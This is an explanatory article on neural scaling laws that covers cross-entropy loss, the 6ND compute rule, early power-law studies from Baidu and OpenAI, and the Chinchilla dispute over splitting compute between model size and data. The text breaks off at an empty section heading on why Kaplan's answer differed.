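# Neural scaling laws: how predictably model size, data and compute trade off

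## What scaling laws measure: loss, parameters, data and compute

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's error to its size, the amount of data it trains on and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers find these formulas by experiment. Most are a power of one quantity or a sum of such powers, and for language models they have held over wide ranges. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) reported a relation between error and training computation that spans eight orders of magnitude.

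Developers mainly use scaling laws to plan large training runs. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that a developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once. Developers therefore train many small models, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate to the large one. In late 2026 the same measure of error entered the debate on AI safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied with Anthropic's own curve.

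### Next-token prediction and the loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokenizer that Kaplan and colleagues used had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and turned about 16 billion words of web text into about 23 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

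The loss measures how far the predictions fall short. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the true continuation, then the natural logarithm of that probability with its sign reversed. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, in units called nats. Suppose a model reads the sentence "Rain fell all night" and assigns these invented probabilities:

| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
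|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | fell | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Rain fell | all | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Rain fell all | night | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The loss on this sentence is the average of the last column, 2.30 nats. A lower loss is better. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that gave each of 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8. Some publications call the loss log-perplexity, as the machine-learning author Raschka (2026) explains in a note on OpenAI's chart in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is 10, so the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

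The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the three probabilities, which is 0.001. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, and dividing the sum by the number of tokens makes it possible to compare texts of different lengths. Logarithms also connect prediction with compression. An ideal code needs about 10 bits to store an event of probability 0.001, so a model that predicts text better can also store it in less space. Pachocki treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing.

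Scaling laws use the loss on text that the model has not seen, since a model could lower its loss on familiar text by memorizing it. Kaplan and colleagues held back 660 million tokens for this test. The loss also depends on the choice of text and on the tokenizer. Computer code usually has a lower loss than fiction because it is more repetitive, and a tokenizer that cuts words into smaller pieces lowers the loss per token by spreading the same uncertainty over more tokens. So a loss of 2.3 on one company's test set and 2.1 on another's do not show which model is better.

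### Parameters, tokens and compute

A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count, N, is the usual measure of model size. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. Kaplan and colleagues excluded from N the parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them.

D is the number of training tokens. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) defines an epoch, for neural networks in general, as one pass through the whole training set. Large language models have often trained for roughly one epoch, though rarely for exactly one. Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 3.4 passes through its Wikipedia articles but on only 13% of its code dataset. When every token is new, the training loss is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen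 text, and Hoffmann and colleagues used it that way.

All of this concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, some procedure scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model, which produces an answer one token at a time while its parameters stay fixed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, emphasizes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. That stage nevertheless teaches models much of what users value in them, such as writing code and solving science problems.

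Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, that training takes. For the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, a short rule gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, starts its derivation with a single matrix of parameters. Suppose the matrix has P inputs and M outputs, and therefore PM parameters, and that T tokens pass through it. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2TPM operations. The backward pass calculates how the loss would respond to small changes in the matrix's parameters and in its inputs. The first result determines how training adjusts the parameters, and the second is needed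 for the same calculation in the preceding layer. Each takes a matrix multiplication of the same size as the forward one, so the backward pass takes 4TPM operations and the total is 6TPM. Adding up all the matrices in the network replaces PM with N, and running through the whole training set replaces T with D, which gives 6ND.

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the rules give about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for training and 1.4 × 10^11 per token at inference. The model would therefore have to process 4.2 trillion tokens at inference, three times its training data, before inference used as much compute as training. Some papers report compute in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Chinchilla's training comes to about 6,800 petaflop-days.

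The approximation is accurate enough for most purposes. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. It fails in some known cases:

- With very long inputs, the cost of attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another, stops being negligible. By the estimate in How To Scale Your Model, it becomes the larger part of training compute once the input is longer than eight times the width of the network, or about 64,000 tokens for a network 8,000 units wide.
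- Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. N in the cost rules then has to be the number of parameters active for a token, which can be far below the total.
- The ratio of two to one between backward and forward passes is itself an approximation. The research group Epoch AI puts it at one to one for a network's first layer, and at three to one for other layers in some networks that train on small batches of data.

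If a model trains for several epochs, D in the compute formula has to count every token processed, including repeats. A repeated token takes as much compute as a new one, even if the model learns less from it.

### Power laws with a floor

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. The form that most of the later literature uses adds a constant:

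L = E + A/X^a

L is the loss and X is the resource, which may be N, D or C. E, A and a are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. The formula applies when nothing else limits the model, so a law for parameters requires enough data, and a law for data requires a large enough model. The second term is the reducible loss, and the scaling exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as X grows. E is the irreducible loss, which according to the formula would remain however large X became.

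The loss must have a floor because text is not fully predictable. After "She opened the", the next word might be "door", "letter" or "window", and no amount of training can determine which one a particular writer chose. This remaining uncertainty, called the entropy of the text, is a property of the data, not the model. The loss of a model that keeps improving approaches the entropy from above, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) sets out formally. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the interpretation of E as an estimate of the entropy and the reducible loss as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). This interpretation relies on the assumption that an infinitely large transformer with infinite data could match the true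 distribution exactly.

The floor explains why papers often plot the reducible loss. Subtracting E from both sides of the formula and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − a log X, which is a straight line with slope −a. The logarithm of L itself gives a line that bends and flattens as the loss nears E. In the following invented case E is 1.70, the reducible loss starts at 1.00 and the exponent is 0.15:

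| Resource, relative to start | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 | |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 1.83 | 6% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.06 | 1.76 | 3% |

Each hundredfold increase halves the reducible loss, with no sign of slowing. A chart of total loss can appear to level off even while the underlying law holds exactly.

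The irreducible loss, E, is hard to pin down because nobody can observe it. Researchers estimate it by extending a curve far beyond the largest model in the data. Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful value for language even with results from GPT-3, and their formula for language has no term for irreducible loss. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 nats for their own training text. An error in E changes the reducible loss at every point, which changes the exponent.

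### Predictable and cheap

The exponents for language models are small. Halving the reducible loss requires multiplying the resource by 2^(1/a), where a is the exponent. That factor is about 100 for an exponent of 0.15 and 2^20, or about a million, for 0.05. If a training run cost $1 million and prices stayed the same, halving its reducible loss would cost about $100 million with the larger exponent and about $1 trillion with the smaller one. Even a small rise in the exponent, from 0.05 to 0.06, cuts the factor from about a million to about 100,000.

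Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.050 for loss against training compute, while the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted imply about 0.15 when compute is split optimally between parameters and data. Much of this gap arises because Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no floor, so their exponent describes the total loss, while Hoffmann and colleagues' describes only the reducible part. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has a loss of about 2.58 nats, of which about a third is reducible. At that point, an exponent of 0.15 on the reducible part lowers the total loss at about the same rate as an exponent of 0.05 on the whole. The two formulas can therefore agree over the range of the experiments and still diverge far beyond it.

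Scaling laws became influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, which lets researchers predict the loss of an expensive model from smaller ones. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes this point and also notes how small the exponents are. A developer may therefore know quite precisely how much the next hundredfold increase in compute will reduce loss, and may find that the reduction is small.

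### Three separate questions

Discussions of "scaling" often run together three questions that need different evidence.

A curve with three adjustable constants will pass close to most smooth sets of points, so a good fit to past runs is little evidence that a scaling law can predict loss. A better test is to fit the formula to small models, then train a much larger one and compare its loss with the prediction. Even if the prediction is accurate, the result applies only to similar conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

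The compute formulas show how much of one resource can be traded for another. Under C ≈ 6ND, the compute used to train Chinchilla could also have trained a model four times as large on a quarter of the data. At 2N FLOPs per token, a model half the size can generate twice as much text with the same inference compute. But the results may not be equally good. That depends on how the loss responds to each resource and, for inference, on how much a model gains from longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

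Loss is an imperfect measure of a model's abilities because it is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Kaplan regards it as a good forecast of a model's strength after pretraining, but later training can change what the model can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi, 2026) observed that the loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He attributed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the move to reasoning models.

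## 2017 to 2020: the first power laws for neural networks

Researchers plotted error against the amount of training data long before large language models existed. *Learning Curves* (1993), by Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories, proposed a way to predict how well a classifier would suit a task, so that developers could avoid training poor candidates on a whole database. Theorists mostly derived curves in which error falls as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. With an exponent of 0.5, four times as much data halves the error, but neural networks on real tasks turned out to improve more slowly than that.

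### Learning curves at Baidu

The first broad measurements came from the Chinese technology company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues took subsets of each training set, each about twice as large as the last. They searched for the best model at each size and recorded its error on data held back from training. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

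| Task | Error measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Machine translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 36,000 times |

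The last column is calculated from the exponents and ignores any floor on the error. Rows with different error measures are not strictly comparable. On the same image task, for example, the exponent rose to 0.488 when a network was scored as correct if any of its top five guesses was right.

With very little data, the image classifiers did no better than guessing, and the power law began only once they had more. Hestness and colleagues expected the curves to flatten eventually near a floor, but none of their real tasks reached that point. Changing the design moved a curve up or down but did not change its slope, so no design they tried made error fall faster as data was added. For example, two quite different kinds of recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, had nearly the same exponent for word prediction. A developer could therefore compare designs on small datasets.

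The best model size also grew predictably with the amount of data, roughly as its 0.69 power for word prediction. This suggested that data had to grow faster than model size, but OpenAI concluded the opposite about two years later.

### One formula for size and data

Baidu's curves described the best model for each dataset and gave no formula for other combinations. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, trained between 42 and 49 combinations of model size and data size on each of nine image and text datasets. For each dataset they fitted all the results with one formula, whose core is:

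L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the task's error measure. The two power-law terms are added together, so a larger model cannot remove the error caused by too little data. The full formula has an extra factor for the region where a network performs no better than random guessing.

To test the formula, they fitted it to small configurations and predicted the results of larger ones. For ImageNet, a collection of images, the fit used at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the images. The predictions for larger configurations were off by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. For WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, the figures were 0.5% and 1.7%.

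Rosenfeld and colleagues also derived a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. If compute is proportional to N times D, the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)), where a is the exponent for size and b the exponent for data. On WikiText-103, a was 0.56 and b was 0.74, so the best N grows as C^0.57, a fairly even split. Their two smaller text datasets give powers of 0.70 and 0.82 instead, so experiments of this size could not settle how compute should be divided. The largest text dataset had 100 million words, and its base model had 41 million parameters. Rosenfeld later noted in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) that OpenAI had found very similar results for language at a much larger scale.

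### OpenAI's laws for size, data and compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They reported three separate laws:

- **Parameters:** L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, for models trained close to convergence on ample data.
- **Data:** L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, for large models whose training stops once the loss on unseen text no longer falls.
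- **Compute:** L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop-days, for the best model size at each budget and small batches of data.

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Doubling the data multiplies it by 0.94, and doubling the compute by 0.97. The large constants depend on the tokenizer, so they have no deeper meaning. None of the laws includes a minimum loss above zero, although Kaplan and colleagues expected the trends to level off eventually.

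The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. As the loss on the kind of text used in training fell, the loss on other kinds, such as books and Wikipedia, stayed higher by a nearly constant amount.

A joint law covers cases in which both size and data are limited:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

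The fit gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13, slightly different from the values in the separate laws. The second term represents overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to new text. With unlimited data this term vanishes, leaving a law for N alone. At 1 billion tokens, increasing the model from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss only from 2.96 to 2.79 nats. At 22 billion tokens, the same increase lowers it from 2.77 to 2.37 nats.

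The penalty for overfitting depends on N^0.74/D, where N is model size and D is dataset size, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid it. The formula fitted poorly for the smallest dataset, where one pass through the data took 40 updates.

### Model size and training time

A network trains in steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of text, estimates which small changes to the parameters would reduce the loss, and makes them. Estimates from a small batch are noisy, so doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps needed. Estimates from a very large batch are already accurate, and doubling it mostly wastes computation. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with this equation:

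(S/S_min − 1)(T/T_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, and T is the number of examples processed, which for language models means tokens. S_min and T_min are their lowest possible values. The critical batch size is T_min/S_min. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples.

In the language models of Kaplan and colleagues, the critical batch size depended on the loss and not directly on model size. It doubled with every 13% fall in the loss and reached one to two million tokens for the largest models. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) criticizes the strong assumptions behind a common shortcut that infers the critical batch size from the noise in gradient estimates. This criticism does not apply to the main analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, which relied on direct measurements.

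With the batch size accounted for, they could describe how the loss falls during training when data is unlimited:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S_min)^0.76

The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach if it trained forever. The second is the excess that remains because training stopped. The formula gives these losses in nats:

| Parameters | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps | Unlimited steps |
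|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.11 | 2.86 | 2.80 |
| 1 billion | 2.65 | 2.40 | 2.35 |

At a fixed and very large batch size, training a model with ten times the parameters takes the same compute as training for ten times the steps. Compared with a short run of the smaller model, the extra parameters lower the loss by 0.46 nats and the extra steps lower it by 0.25. Model size and training time can therefore only partly replace each other. The smaller model's loss never falls below 2.80 nats, which the larger model reaches after about 6,000 steps.

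### Where extra compute should go

The advice to build larger models follows from this formula. Compute is C = 6NBS, where B is the batch size in tokens. Kaplan and colleagues held C fixed and solved for the N with the lowest loss. At that point, the second term is 0.077/0.76, or about 10%, of the first, so an efficient run stops when the loss is about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. Compared with training to within 2% of that level, stopping there takes 2.7 times the parameters but 65% less compute to reach the same loss.

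Since the ratio between the two terms of the loss stays constant, both shrink in proportion as the compute budget grows. To divide the loss by a factor k, model size N has to grow by about k^13, the batch size by k^4.8 and the number of steps by k^1.3. Compute C is the product of the three, so it grows by about k^19, and N should grow roughly as C^(13/19), or C^0.68. Kaplan and colleagues predicted an exponent of 0.71 and measured 0.73 from their training runs.

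Their measured trends give the following result for an increase from one petaflop-day to ten, with compute adjusted for batch size:

| Quantity | Grows as | At 1 petaflop-day | At 10 petaflop-days | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | C^0.73 | 1.3 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.4 |
| Training tokens | C^0.27 | 20 billion | 37 billion | 1.9 |
| Batch size, in tokens | C^0.24 | 2.0 million | 3.5 million | 1.7 |
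| Minimum steps | C^0.03 | 5,400 | 5,800 | 1.07 |
| Loss, in nats | C^−0.05 | 2.66 | 2.37 | 0.89 |

Most of any additional compute goes into a larger model. Nearly all the additional data goes into larger batches, which many chips can process in parallel, so the number of training steps barely increases. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

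The advice and the data law address different problems. The data law describes a large model that trains on a limited dataset until it stops improving. In the compute problem, fresh text is plentiful and a larger model learns more from each token. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the advice can look inconsistent with the separate laws, because the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters.

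Kaplan and colleagues summed up their view as "Big models may be more important than big data." They cautioned that they had no theory to explain when the laws would hold and had not tried higher learning rates (larger parameter changes per step) for short runs. Later researchers rejected their split of compute between model size and data, and traced the error to how Kaplan's team had set up and measured its small runs.

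The laws also contradicted one another when extended, because the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for so few tokens. The two predictions cross at around 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, though each value could be off by a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their laws had to fail by that point, and guessed that 1.7 nats might be close to the entropy of text. They described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away, but Google's PaLM passed the compute figure in 2022, with about 29,000 petaflop-days by the count in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

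### GPT-3

OpenAI acted on the advice within months. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters for every token. They trained it on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter, and cited the scaling-law analysis as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. They could have used more text, since they had collected about 500 billion tokens and the run used less than half of the largest source, a filtered crawl of the web.

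Taken literally, the formulas would have led to a larger model than GPT-3, trained on less data. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop-days of compute, they give roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters and 150 to 180 billion tokens, depending on the adjustment for batch size. One of the methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used in 2022 puts the right amount of data for a 175-billion-parameter model at 4.3 trillion tokens, 14 times what GPT-3 received. In the meantime, other developers made choices similar to GPT-3's. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens.

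GPT-3 also tested the compute law. Brown and colleagues plotted the loss of models from 100,000 to 175 billion parameters and found that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations. This was good evidence that loss could be predicted, but not for the proposed split of compute between model size and data, because all eight main models, from 125 million parameters up, trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Nobody had trained a smaller model on several trillion tokens to see whether it would do better.

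### Images, video and mathematics

Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the laws held outside language. They trained transformers to predict images pixel by pixel, compressed video, pairs of images and captions, and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems. In each domain the loss followed a power law plus a constant. The exponent for compute ranged from 0.10 for images of 32 by 32 pixels to 0.19 for images of 8 by 8, with video at 0.14 and mathematics at 0.17. They were surprised that the best model size for a compute budget C grew as roughly C^0.7 in every domain.

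Larger models could keep improving in useful ways even when their loss was close to its floor. When models that predicted images of 32 by 32 pixels were trained further to classify pictures, their classification error kept falling as a power of model size, even among models whose prediction loss had almost levelled off.

In the mathematics experiments, models trained on problems up to a certain difficulty and then attempted harder ones. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only because they had also learned the training problems better. A small and a large model with the same training loss did about equally well. The question fully determines the correct answer, so the answer's entropy is zero, yet the fits to the harder problems have floors of 0.14 and 0.28 nats. A fitted floor can therefore reflect a model's failure to generalize as well as randomness in the data.

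These results covered so many kinds of data that the power laws were unlikely to come from some quirk of English web text, and Baidu's earlier curves had already shown that they did not require transformers. Researchers still had to train a series of models on a new kind of data to work out its exponent. The results also did not independently confirm the advice on model size. Henighan and colleagues used one architecture and much the same methods throughout, and did not correct for batch size, so a flaw in the approach could have produced similar exponents in every domain. They warned that they had not yet trained models in the range where the rule calls for far fewer tokens than parameters.

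## 2022 to 2024: Chinchilla and the dispute over how to split compute

After GPT-3, developers continued to spend most of their additional compute on model size. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest models of the period, had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens, fewer than GPT-3. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues reported that such models were far too large for their training data. They found that model size and data should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2 each for ten times the compute, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any additional compute into a larger model.

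"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022), the Chinchilla paper, reports results from over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

### Three ways to estimate the best split

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute C wants the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D that give the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between the two.

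In one method, the researchers chose model sizes from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times, with the longest run planned to be 16 times as long as the shortest. They recorded the loss throughout each run. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. Power laws fitted to these results had model size N and training tokens D both growing as C^0.50, where C is compute.

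Another method used isoFLOP curves, which plot loss against model size at a fixed compute budget. For each of nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the team trained models of different sizes, giving each one just enough tokens to use up the budget. Each curve forms a valley because loss rises when a model is too small to learn enough from its data or so large that it is trained on too little data. The team fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size. As compute grew, the best model size N grew as C^0.49 and the best token count D as C^0.51.

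The remaining method was a parametric fit, which describes all the final losses with one formula. It has the same form as the one that Rosenfeld and colleagues had used in 2019:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss a model with N parameters would have even after perfect training, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A computer search adjusted the five constants to bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the observed losses, giving little weight to outliers. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

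### Deriving the split from the formula

The best split follows from this formula and the compute rule C = 6ND. The rule fixes D once N is chosen, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

At the lowest point of the valley, a small change in N leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

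Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side measures how much the loss falls when N grows by a small percentage, and the right side measures the same for D. At the best split, 1% more parameters therefore reduces the loss as much as 1% more data. If the left side is larger, moving compute from data to model size lowers the loss.

Solving for N and then D gives:

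N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With the published exponents, N grows as C^(0.28/0.62), or C^0.45, and D as C^0.55. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.46 and 0.54 because they worked with unrounded values. The data exponent is in the numerator for N because the two reducible terms have to shrink in proportion. If extra data lowers its term more slowly than extra parameters lower theirs, data has to grow faster than model size.

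### Where 20 tokens per parameter comes from

Dividing D by N gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

D/N = (1/G²)·(C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

This ratio is the same at every compute budget only if α equals β, because the exponent of C is then zero. With the published exponents, the ratio rises by 20% to 25% for every tenfold increase in compute.

Equal exponents make the ratio constant but do not make it 20. That number comes from the experiments, through A and B. These are the ratios that the three methods give for models of different sizes, calculated from the token counts in the study:

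| Parameters | Fixed model sizes | IsoFLOP curves | Parametric fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

The rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter summarizes the first two columns. The parametric fit differs from them by a factor of more than two at 67 billion parameters, and no one explained the difference for two years.

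The ratio is hard to measure precisely. If both exponents are 0.35, it equals (B/A)^(1/0.35), so a twofold error in B/A changes the ratio about sevenfold.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods gave an optimal size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for a model trained with the compute DeepMind had spent on Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end of that range for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Gopher.

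Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost all the tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It scored higher in 51 subjects and lower in four. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% and scored lower on four. It also beat GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tasks for which scores were available. Because it was a quarter of Gopher's size, it needed about a quarter of the compute to produce each token.

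Chinchilla also had lower loss than Gopher on every test set in the Pile, a large collection of text. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight because Chinchilla had trained on four times as much text and was therefore more likely to have seen some of the test material.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of data. In smaller experiments, the new optimizer alone lowered the loss. A better-controlled test used 10^21 FLOP, for which Kaplan's law gives an optimal size of 4.7 billion parameters and the fixed-size method gives 2.9 billion. The team trained a model close to each size with the same batch size and learning rate, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. They had no further tests between that budget and Chinchilla's,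 which is nearly 600 times as large.

### The error in the parametric fit

Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish the losses of their individual runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered many of them from a chart. In the chart, each run is a dot whose position shows its model size and compute and whose color shows its loss. The team, at Epoch AI, extracted the coordinates and color of each dot from the image file and matched the colors to the printed scale. This gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats. They recovered 245 runs, set aside five outliers with very little data per parameter, and repeated the parametric fit on the other 240:

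| Constant | Original fit | New fit | Standard error of new fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for best N | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The original fit had two faults. First, the published exponents were rounded. Using 0.28 for β instead of 0.285 overstates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rounding caused most of the poor match to the recovered losses, and the unrounded constants, shown in the table, fit much better but still not as well as they could. Second, the program that searched for the constants averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the search stopped before it found the best fit. The original team confirmed this.

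The same fault explains the original paper's suspiciously narrow 80% confidence interval for the exponent of N, 0.454 to 0.455. Researchers obtain such an interval by refitting the formula to many random samples of their runs and measuring how much the exponent varies. A search that stops early stays near its starting point each time, so the exponent hardly varies. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times as wide. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, they calculated that the original interval would have required about 600,000 training runs.

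The correction removes the disagreement between the three methods. Besiroglu and colleagues put the ratio implied by the original constants at about 70 tokens per parameter, while their own constants imply about 20. For Gopher's compute, the new constants give a best size of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla. They also show what was wrong with Gopher:

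| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute, because the reducible loss falls slowly as compute grows. By the corrected formula, a run with the best split could have reached Gopher's loss with about half Gopher's compute. Smaller departures from the best split waste much less compute. A 40-billion-parameter model, the size the faulty fit recommended, would have wasted only about a tenth of the compute budget.

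With the new constants, the exponent for reducible loss against compute rises from about 0.155 to 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute instead of about 90 times. But the estimated floor is 0.12 nats higher, which leaves less loss to remove.

The parameter counts in the original study were ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated them from the published dimensions of 50 models. For every model, the standard formula gave a different count from the one reported, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters still stayed near 20 whichever count they used.

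Besiroglu and colleagues found that, for budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit. The estimated exponents also depend on the fitting method. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to 217 of the recovered runs, but they measured errors in the loss rather than its logarithm and gave outliers full weight, which produced an exponent of 0.57 for N. Analyses of the same experiments have therefore given exponents from 0.46 to 0.57, all well below Kaplan's 0.73.

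### Why Kaplan's answer was different

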